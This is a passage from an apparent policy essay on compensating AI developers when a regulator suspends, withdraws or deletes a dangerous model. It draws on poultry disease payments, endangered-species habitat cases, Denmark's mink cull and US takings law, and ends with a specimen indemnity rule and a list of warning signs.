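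The paperwork checks achieved very little. No farm failed them, but investigators found lapses at infected farms that had a plan. One owner avoided the checks, and six of that owner's farms in the same area became infected.

By November 2024, the bird flu outbreak that began in 2022 had cost APHIS more than $1.4 billion, including $1.25 billion in payments to owners. At least 67 commercial farms had been infected two or more times, including 19 infected at least three times. These 67 farms received about $227 million, or 18 percent of the payments to owners. APHIS saw a risk that owners would neglect biosecurity because they expected it to keep paying. The repeat infections are consistent with that but do not prove it, because some farms lie beside wetlands where wild birds carry the virus and would face repeated infections under any payment rule. The $227 million also appears to include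 payments for first infections.

APHIS wanted inspectors on site because the person holding a camera chooses what it shows. An inspector in a barn may notice signs of rats or hear air moving through a hole in the wall. A farm that does not correct the problems inspectors find receives no payment if it is infected again in the same outbreak (APHIS, 2025). APHIS reopened the rule for public comment in March 2025 but kept it in force. In September 2025, its *National Poultry Improvement Plan and Auxiliary Provisions* (2025) also tied payments for a milder form of bird flu to biosecurity plans.

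It is still unclear whether the inspections work. Some previously infected farms volunteered for inspection before it became compulsory, and none was reinfected within 180 days of the audit and restocking. The National Provisioner's *USDA invests $1 billion in avian influenza strategy* reports that about 150 facilities following the department's wildlife protocols had only one outbreak among them. But farms that volunteer for inspections or strict protocols are probably more careful than others to begin with.

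The first year of the compulsory rule is also inconclusive. APHIS's *Status and Epidemiologic Analyses of HPAI-affected Poultry Flocks* (2026) distinguishes between infections that came independently from wildlife and those that probably spread between farms or came from a shared source. Better biosecurity between farms should reduce the second kind, but its share of detections rose from 15.5 percent in 2022 to 43.3 percent in 2024 and 51.2 percent in 2025. The increase doesn't show that the rule failed, because more than half of the 2025 cases of this kind came from clusters in Indiana and Ohio, and nobody knows how many there would have been without the inspections. By April 2026 the outbreak had affected 212 million birds, according to *United States Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza Update* (Antognoli, 2026).

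The audit rule unintentionally removes the financial reason to report from the farms most likely to become infected, because a farm that fails its inspection can no longer expect payment. This matters less with bird flu, because the deaths are obvious and officials test flocks near an infected farm every five to seven days. It could matter a great deal for a hidden danger in an AI model. A developer that had failed a safety audit and forfeited all payment would again have nothing to gain by reporting the danger. Reducing the payment instead of withholding it would preserve some of the incentive.

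The government can also pay for precautions directly. In February 2025 the Secretary of Agriculture announced $500 million for biosecurity and $400 million in relief for affected farmers, and the department offered to cover 75 percent of the cost of fixing problems. This funding for precautions is a second instrument of the kind Gramig and colleagues called for, though it is a subsidy rather than a penalty.

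AI developers also write safety plans, and a law that paid any developer with a plan on file would probably repeat the experience of 2018. Government testers with access to the model could inspect it as poultry inspectors inspect barns. They could also run the dangerous test themselves, whereas a poultry inspector can only judge whether disease is likely to get in.

### Landowners who cut their trees early

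American landowners generally receive no compensation when protections for an endangered species restrict how they use their land. The red-cockaded woodpecker, for example, nests in old living pines in the southeastern United States. Once a colony moves in, the Endangered Species Act can stop the owner from cutting the trees around it. An owner can legally avoid this restriction by cutting the pines before they are old enough to attract woodpeckers.

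In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act* (2003), the economists Dean Lueck and Jeffrey Michael tested whether landowners destroyed habitat to avoid restrictions under the Act. They estimated that sheltering one woodpecker colony could cost an owner up to $200,000 in lost timber. Using data from 1984 to 1990 on more than 1,000 forest plots in North Carolina, they found that owners were more likely to cut plots close to known colonies, and cut the trees there at a younger age.

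Later studies found similar effects. Daowei Zhang's *Endangered Species and Timber Harvesting* (2004) found that owners were 25 percent more likely to cut timber if they knew or believed that woodpeckers lived within a mile. *Is the Endangered Species Act Endangering Species?* (2006), by List, Margolis and Osgood, studied a small owl around Tucson, Arizona. Its preferred estimate was that the prospect of restrictions brought development of the owl's habitat forward by about a year.

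The woodpecker studies compare land near the birds with land farther away, and the two may differ in ways that also affect when owners cut their trees. For instance, woodpeckers choose places with old pines, which are also the most ready for sale. The researchers adjusted for such differences as far as their data allowed. The Tucson study is more convincing on this point because building sped up just after announcements that would have alarmed owners. None of the three studies compared owners who expected payment with owners who did not, so they are evidence that uncompensated restrictions provoke avoidance, but not that compensation would have prevented it.

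A landowner avoids the restriction by destroying something the public wants to keep, but a developer can avoid a withdrawal order by leaving dangerous material out of its training data, which is what the public wants. The harmful equivalent of early cutting is never running the engineer's test. That is harder to detect than cut trees because a skipped test leaves no trace.

Wildlife officials found a partial remedy without compensating owners for restrictions. From 1995 they offered *safe harbor* agreements, which promised owners who looked after the woodpeckers already on their land that they would face no new restrictions if more arrived. An AI regulator could not promise to ignore a model's newly discovered ability to help make weapons, but it could promise not to fine developers based on their own test reports, which would remove one reason to avoid testing.

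### Denmark's mink

The Danish government destroyed the country's mink industry because of an uncertain risk. In 2020 the coronavirus spread through mink farms and back to people. Scientists found a variant, called Cluster 5, in 12 people, and early laboratory work suggested that antibodies might be less effective against it. On November 4, Prime Minister Mette Frederiksen announced that Denmark would kill all its mink, more than 15 million animals, in case the variant undermined the coming vaccines.

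The government had legal power to cull infected herds and those near them, but not healthy herds elsewhere. It admitted this within days, and the agriculture minister resigned two weeks after the announcement. The next day the health ministry said that Cluster 5 had very probably died out. Parliament supplied the missing legal basis only in December, after the animals were dead. It also banned mink farming until the end of 2021, and later extended the ban to the end of 2022.

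The parties agreed in January 2021 on compensation of up to 18.8 billion kroner, about $3 billion. This was far more generous than American livestock payments. It covered lost future earnings as well as the animals, and businesses that depended on the farms were also eligible. Nearly all the farmers chose to close for good, and few mink farms opened after the ban ended.

The Mink Commission, an official inquiry, reported in June 2022 that Frederiksen's statements at the press conference had been grossly misleading, although she had not known that the legal basis was missing. It also criticized several senior officials. It could not recover text messages from Frederiksen's phone, which had been set to delete them automatically.

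The mink cull provides little evidence about whether payment encourages reporting. Officials found many of the infections by testing farms, and the compensation deal came after the cull, so it cannot have influenced earlier reporting. There was also no comparable group of unpaid farmers. The Scottish fish farmers in *Booker Aquaculture* received nothing for a similar kind of order, but nobody has compared how the two groups reported disease.

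The mink cull is more informative about irreversible orders. The danger receded within about two weeks, but the government could not bring the herds back. Farmers could not store their animals while scientists repeated the laboratory work, whereas an AI developer can seal its model's weights.

A company also loses less by reporting a danger when the resulting order covers the whole industry. If a regulator withdraws only the reported model, customers move to the developer's rivals, whereas withdrawing every model with the same dangerous ability lets the developer keep its place among its competitors. But compensating a whole industry is more expensive. Five developers with models like the invented one would together lose $7.5 billion in sales income, more than twice what Denmark agreed to pay for its mink.

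## Setting the amount, the payer and the claims procedure

Denmark agreed on payments for its mink farmers only after their animals were dead. If a government wants the promise of payment to influence what AI developers report, it has to settle the terms before it issues any order. The law must specify how much the government will pay, where the money will come from, and what a developer must do to get it.

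### Ways to measure the loss

A developer has invoices and payroll records to show what it spent, but deciding which costs belong to the model is difficult. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive single training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars. But the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 cost OpenAI around $5 billion to develop, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *GPT-5 Margin*. A developer making a claim would choose the broader kind of figure, which includes research as well as the training run, although much of that research also helps it build the next model.

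A model's development cost can also exceed everything it would have earned. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable* concludes that GPT-5 probably did not recoup its development cost during its four months as OpenAI's main model, when it brought in roughly $3 billion in gross profit. If a government had banned GPT-5 on launch day and paid its full cost, OpenAI would have come out about $2 billion ahead. In other cases, paying cost could give the developer too little. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* repeats an example in which a company spends $100 million training a model and earns $200 million in revenue from it the next year. A payment of $100 million would replace only half of that revenue, though the developer would also save the expense of running the model.

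Lost profit comes closest to what the developer loses, but it depends on a forecast of sales that will never happen, and the claimant knows most about the forecast. Market value relies on a similar forecast, but it is the price an outside buyer would have paid, so a buyer's doubts lower it. Refunding users is the cheapest option and protects people who did nothing wrong, but it gives the developer no reason to report anything.

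For the invented developer, a deletion order would lead to these payments if the model loses value evenly over its 12 months:

| Rule | Payment on the first day | Payment after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Development cost | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Lost net income from sales | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| Market value before anyone knew of the danger | $1.7 billion | $850 million |
| Cost, up to that market value | $1.0 billion | $850 million |
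| Cost, up to what an informed buyer would pay | $400 million | $200 million |
| Refunds to users only | Nothing to the developer | Nothing to the developer |

### Why just compensation usually leaves out lost profits

The Supreme Court gave the leading American explanation in *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1945). General Motors had a 20-year lease on a Chicago warehouse full of car parts. In 1942 the government took over the space for about a year, and a jury awarded the company $38,597.86, based on the rent for an empty building. General Motors said it had spent more than $46,000 moving its stock and lost more than $31,000 in fixtures, while still owing its landlord about $40,000 in rent.

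Justice Roberts explained that the Fifth Amendment protects the owner's rights in the property itself, not the business the owner runs with it. An owner who sold a warehouse to a private buyer would also have to move out and might lose customers, and the buyer would not pay extra for that. So when the government takes property outright, it owes nothing for future profits, moving costs or goodwill. Roberts admitted that this does not make the owner whole and that the results "often are harsh", but said that any remedy was up to Congress. Congress can provide one through an indemnity statute.

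The exclusion matters less for an AI model than for a warehouse, because expected income is the main reason anyone would buy a model. The invented model's value of $1.7 billion consists entirely of expected income. The developer could not recover income that only it could earn, from its reputation or its existing customers. The Supreme Court said in *United States v. Petty Motor Co* (1946) that market value follows general demand for the property, not the owner's needs. If an outside buyer could earn only $1.2 billion from the weights, a court might award that amount.

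The gap can be much wider for contracts. In *De Laval Steam Turbine Co. v. United States*, the company would have made more than $300,000 on three contracts that the government canceled, but the trial court valued them at $8,500 and the Supreme Court upheld the award. A developer should therefore be wary of basing its claim on its customer contracts.

General Motors did better on the temporary use of its warehouse. Roberts held that the government owed what a long-term tenant would charge someone for short-term use of the space, and that moving costs could be used as evidence of that price. Otherwise the government could take property in small pieces and pay very little for each. A regulator that kept renewing a short suspension would raise the same concern. In *Kimball Laundry* (1949), the Supreme Court again used the probable rent, and declined to compare the property's value before and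 after the taking. That could hurt an AI developer if a rival released a better model during the suspension, because the suspended model might lose far more value than a few weeks' rent would cover.

### *Pung* and payment below market value

On June 23, 2026, while Fable 5 was still off the market, the Supreme Court decided *Pung v. Isabella County*, a case about compensation below market value. A Michigan county had taken the Pung family's house over $2,241.93 in property tax and sold it at auction for $76,008. The county had assessed the house at $194,400, and the buyer resold it within 18 months for $195,000. The lower courts gave the family the auction price less the tax, but the family wanted compensation based on market value.

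The Court ruled unanimously that the auction price is the right starting point, at least if the sale is fair by the country's historical standards. Justice Alito relied on centuries of practice in which governments sold property for unpaid taxes and returned only the surplus. He added that owners can usually avoid such a sale by borrowing against the house or selling it themselves. The Court left open whether the county's procedure had been fair and sent the case back.

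Neither reason fits a deletion order well. There is no long-standing practice of selling dangerous models cheaply and treating the sale price as compensation, and a developer surprised by its model's abilities had no bill it could have paid to keep the model. Alito also wrote that market value remains the default when the government takes property for a public use. The Pungs' co-counsel stressed this limit in *Pung decided just compensation may not always mean fair market value* (2026).

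But that default already had two exceptions, and both are a concern for AI developers. Courts may use another measure when market value is too hard to find, or when paying it would cause "manifest injustice" to the owner or the public. Developers rarely sell the weights of their best models, so a government could plausibly invoke the first exception and offer development cost instead. It could invoke the second by arguing that the public should not pay $1.7 billion for something that endangers it.

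*Pung* may also weaken the principle that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not on what the government gained. The law professor Ilya Somin criticized the decision for departing from that principle (Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Issues Terrible Takings Decision in Pung v. Isabella County*). A developer whose weights the government destroys relies heavily on the principle, because the government gains nothing it could sell.

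### Value before or after the danger is known

The pesticide formula, which pays cost up to a cap of market value, gives very different results depending on what the imagined buyer knows. If the buyer has not heard of the danger, the hypothetical developer receives its cost of $1.0 billion on the first day. If the buyer knows about the danger and would pay only $400 million, for the few uses officials might still permit, the developer receives $400 million.

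Constitutional law does not clearly settle which buyer to imagine when valuing the model. In *Pung*, Justice Thomas wrote separately that market value excludes any change caused by the taking itself, so a deletion order cannot reduce what the government owes for the deletion. But the model was dangerous before the order, and the government could reasonably argue that an informed buyer would always have paid less. If the statute does not specify which buyer to assume, the government and the developer could end up disputing $600 million.

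The thresholds worked out earlier help to choose. At a 40 percent chance of discovery, getting a report of a known danger took a payment of $700 million with a $500 million penalty for silence, or $500 million with a $1.0 billion penalty. Here is how the two valuations compare:

| | Payment of $1.0 billion | Payment of $400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting, with a $500 million penalty for silence | $300 million better than silence | $300 million worse than silence |
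| Reporting, with a $1.0 billion penalty for silence | $500 million better than silence | $100 million worse than silence |
| An honest developer's expected result from a model with a 50 percent chance of withdrawal | $250 million gain | $50 million loss |

Paying the informed buyer's price therefore discourages reckless building but does not lead to a report unless the penalty rises to $1.25 billion. The higher valuation does lead to a report, and it exceeds the $900 million needed to make the developer test voluntarily. But it also makes a wasteful gamble profitable, and it leaves the developer with so little at stake that spending $50 million on safety work to cut the chance of withdrawal by 10 percentage points would only just pay for itself.

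A better rule would value the model as if nobody knew of the danger and then pay a fixed share of that value. If the penalty is $1.0 billion, a share of 50 percent, or $500 million, is enough. If the penalty is $500 million, the share has to be 70 percent, or $700 million. Deletion also ends internal use, so the payments needed rise to $620 million with the larger penalty and $820 million with the smaller one. These figures are for one hypothetical company, and a legislature would have to redo the calculation with real accounts and a range of assumptions about discovery.

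### How fast a model loses value

An appraiser who gets the speed of obsolescence wrong can misjudge a payment by hundreds of millions of dollars. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, OpenAI's o1-mini held the record for 96 days from September 2024, and its successor o1 held it for 104 days. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 overtook it in April 2025. Epoch AI also found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, and that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the leading models by a year or less.

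A model can keep earning after it loses a record, because customers do not switch immediately. But the invented case so far spreads income evenly over a year, which is probably too simple. Suppose the same $1.5 billion arrives as $800 million in the first three months, then $400 million, $200 million and $100 million in the next three quarters. A three-month suspension at launch would cost the developer $800 million instead of $375 million. After six months, only $300 million would remain, so an appraiser who assumed even income would overstate the remaining value by $450 million.

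Appraisers should start from the model's monthly income before the order and the sales records of the developer's earlier models. The developer's presentations to investors are weaker evidence because their purpose was to raise money.

### Who should pay

The Judgment Fund could easily bear one large claim. *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, by the American budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, reports that the Fund paid about $60 billion from 2008 to 2025, an average of $3.3 billion a year. In 2020 it paid $14.2 billion, mostly for broken contracts. Five payments of $1.0 billion would exceed the annual average but not the 2020 total. Payment is also quick once a case is over. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the Treasury usually processes a complete electronic claim in two weeks, but that its system cannot accept an amount of $100 million or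 more. An official would therefore have to enter a $1.0 billion award in 11 parts.

Agencies rarely have to reimburse the Judgment Fund, so a regulator can issue an order without endangering its own budget. Ferguson and Gray thought this protection for the EPA may have mattered more to some supporters of the 1988 pesticide amendments than the money saved. But officials may order deletion too readily when somebody else pays. Congress makes agencies reimburse the Fund for some contract and discrimination claims, which supporters say encourages agencies to avoid liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025). A bill of $1.0 billion, however, could make it impossible for an AI regulator to issue any order. A milder way to discourage hasty orders would be to require officials to publish the expected payment with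 each one.

An administration could also use the Judgment Fund to make deals that Congress never approved. In 2026 the Trump administration agreed to pay four energy companies a total of about $1.9 billion from the Fund to give up offshore wind leases. Critics question whether these deals settled real disputes, since nobody had filed a lawsuit. A government could similarly pay a favored AI company to withdraw a model that was about to fail commercially. An indemnity statute should forbid payment without a published finding of danger.

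If Congress instead appropriates money for each claim, it keeps control but makes the promise of compensation much less believable. The Congressional Research Service recounts that in the early republic, Congress granted only about 6 percent of petitions for money, often after years. By contrast, in the 70 years to 1933, it refused to fund just 15 court judgments. A developer without a court judgment would be in a position closer to that of the petitioners. Having to ask for billions in public could also make a regulator hesitate to order a withdrawal or deletion. A standing reserve, say $5 billion that Congress votes in advance, would avoid both problems until the money ran out.

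An industry levy would make developers share the cost of a danger their industry creates. Pesticide law shows how to divide one up. The 1988 amendments charged up to $150,000 for reviewing each active ingredient, split the fee among its makers by market share, and reduced it for small businesses, according to the EPA. But those reviews cost a tiny fraction of what an AI indemnity would. If five developers each had $6 billion in annual revenue, a levy of 1 percent would raise $300 million a year and take more than three years to cover one payment of $1.0 billion. A regulator with an almost empty fund might also delay acting. The levy would therefore work better if the Treasury paid first and the levy repaid it, with higher rates for developers that fail safety audits.

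If a levy went into an account set aside for indemnities, it could block access to the Judgment Fund, which cannot pay when another source is legally available, even one that holds too little money. Congress could avoid this by sending the levy to the general Treasury and naming the Fund as the source of payment, as the U.S. Code's *§ 136m. Indemnities* does for farmers.

Private insurance would not deter the regulator, since neither the agency nor the taxpayer pays. But insurers are unlikely to offer full cover at a sensible price. They could more realistically cover the first $100 million or so and inspect the developer's safety work in return. Leaving that first part of the loss to the company also fits a GAO warning about contractors who cleaned up toxic waste sites. GAO found that by offering unlimited indemnities, the government might take on risks that the contractors would have accepted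 as a cost of doing business.

On balance, the Judgment Fund is the best source to pay developers first, because it is the only existing source that is both large enough and independent of the regulator's budget. A levy should recover part of the money later.

### From suspension to final payment

The procedure has to finish while the model could still be sold. *Procedures for Regulation of Pesticides* (1993), from the Administrative Conference of the United States, reports that formal hearings on pesticide cancellations have averaged more than 1,000 days, nearly three times the invented model's selling life. An AI regulator therefore needs a power like the EPA's to suspend a product until the case is decided, but with a hearing within weeks.

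There should be a consequence when officials miss the deadline. If the suspension lapses, a dangerous model could return to the market because of a staffing problem, but if it continues without compensation, officials have little reason to hurry. A compromise is to keep the model off the market and pay the developer for each extra day, which comes to about $4.1 million a day in the invented case.

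Independent appraisers should value the model, because the agency wants a low figure and the developer a high one. They would need access to the sealed weights and the sales records. Binding arbitration like that in *Monsanto* is one option. Another is for developers to declare a value for each model every year and pay the levy on it, with the declared value limiting the payment if the government issues an order. At a levy of 1 percent, though, adding $1 billion to the declared value costs only $10 million a year, so a developer that sees more than a 1 percent chance of an order that year can expect to gain by overstating the value. The declaration can therefore supplement an appraisal but not replace it. The declared value might also bind the government, since Justice Thomas argued in *Pung* that a county cannot tax a house at one value and then compensate its owner at a lower one.

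The government should deduct from the compensation whatever else the developer recovers, as the EPA did with refunds for DCPA. This includes insurance payouts, income from continued sales abroad and saved running costs. Deducting all of the insurance money would discourage developers from buying insurance, so they should keep an amount equal to their premiums. Claimants should also sign a statement that their claim is true. In its model wording for DCPA claims, the EPA warns that anyone who knowingly makes a false claim may owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty, which would be at least $2.1 billion on a wrongful payment of $700 million.

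The government should pay in installments, with most of the money due once inspectors have sealed the weights and more due when hosts and partners confirm that they have erased their copies. It should hold back the rest for a few years in case evidence of concealment emerges, because a company that has spent the money may be unable to repay it. The Judgment Fund pays only final awards, so the statute would have to treat each installment as a final award.

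A release from further claims makes the government's costs predictable, but a developer will sign one only if the indemnity is worth more than a lawsuit. If a developer could win $1.7 billion under the Takings Clause for deleted weights, a $700 million offer is attractive as long as the developer thinks its chance of winning is below about 41 percent, ignoring delay and legal fees. A developer that loses its indemnity for concealing a danger may still bring a constitutional claim, so the statute needs a separate penalty for concealment.

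Paying only a share of the cost still rewards delay, as the full pesticide formula would. Suppose the rule pays 70 percent of cost, up to 70 percent of the remaining sales value. A developer that learns of a danger on the first day and reports it that day receives $700 million. If it instead waits six months to report, and nobody else discovers the danger first, it has $750 million in income and receives $525 million in compensation. The timely-notice condition therefore has to run from the day the developer learned of the danger. A dated register of tests, kept outside the company, would help to prove when that was.

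### A specimen rule

The following rule is an illustration. It assumes that another law requires developers to test for listed dangers and penalizes concealment.

1. The agency may suspend a model immediately if it publishes a finding that the model poses a serious danger and that waiting for a hearing would be unsafe. It may keep secret evidence in a separate file for the judge.
2. An independent judge hears the developer within 14 days and decides within 45 days whether to lift the suspension or order withdrawal, sealed storage or deletion. If the judge is late, the suspension continues and the Treasury pays the developer its lost net income for each extra day.
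3. If the judge finds that the model is not dangerous, the Treasury pays the net income lost since the first day. *Alternative:* it pays only for the period after the fourteenth day, unless the agency had no reasonable basis for its finding.
4. A developer qualifies for an indemnity if it told the agency about the danger within five days of learning of it. A developer that deliberately avoided a required test does not qualify. *Alternative:* a developer that did not know of the danger, despite proper testing, receives half of the usual indemnity when somebody else finds it.
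5. For a withdrawal, the indemnity is 50 percent of the model's direct development cost, up to 50 percent of its market value just before the developer's report or the agency's first notice, whichever came earlier. The appraisers ignore the danger. *Alternative:* 70 percent, if the penalty for concealment is low. Sealed storage and deletion add a payment for lost internal use.
6. Three appraisers set these amounts within 60 days of the order. The agency and the developer choose one each, and the judge chooses the third. If officials seal a model and later delete it, the appraisers use its value on the day of sealing.
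7. The Treasury deducts other recoveries and saved costs, but lets the developer keep an amount equal to its insurance premiums.
8. The developer refunds customers for service they have paid for and not received. If it is insolvent, the Treasury pays them and takes over their claims against it.
9. The Judgment Fund pays 60 percent of the indemnity when inspectors have sealed the weights or confirmed the withdrawal, 30 percent when the developer has accounted for all known copies, and the rest after two years. A levy on large developers repays half of this to the Treasury over ten years. *Alternative:* taxpayers bear the whole cost.
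10. A developer that accepts the indemnity gives up all other claims over the order. *Alternative:* it may sue for any constitutional compensation above the indemnity.
11. If a court finds within ten years that the developer concealed the danger, the developer repays everything with interest, in addition to any penalty.

### Warning signs

A government could suspect that its rule is failing if it saw any of these patterns:

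- Outside testers and whistleblowers find most of the dangers, and developers report them only afterward.
- Reports arrive mainly when a model is about to be replaced.
- Developers run fewer tests than before, or stop testing for anything that is not on the official list.
- The same developer collects payments repeatedly without changing how it builds models.
- Officials persuade companies to withdraw models informally, leaving no finding and no claim.
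- The number of orders falls when the reserve is low or after a large payment attracts criticism.
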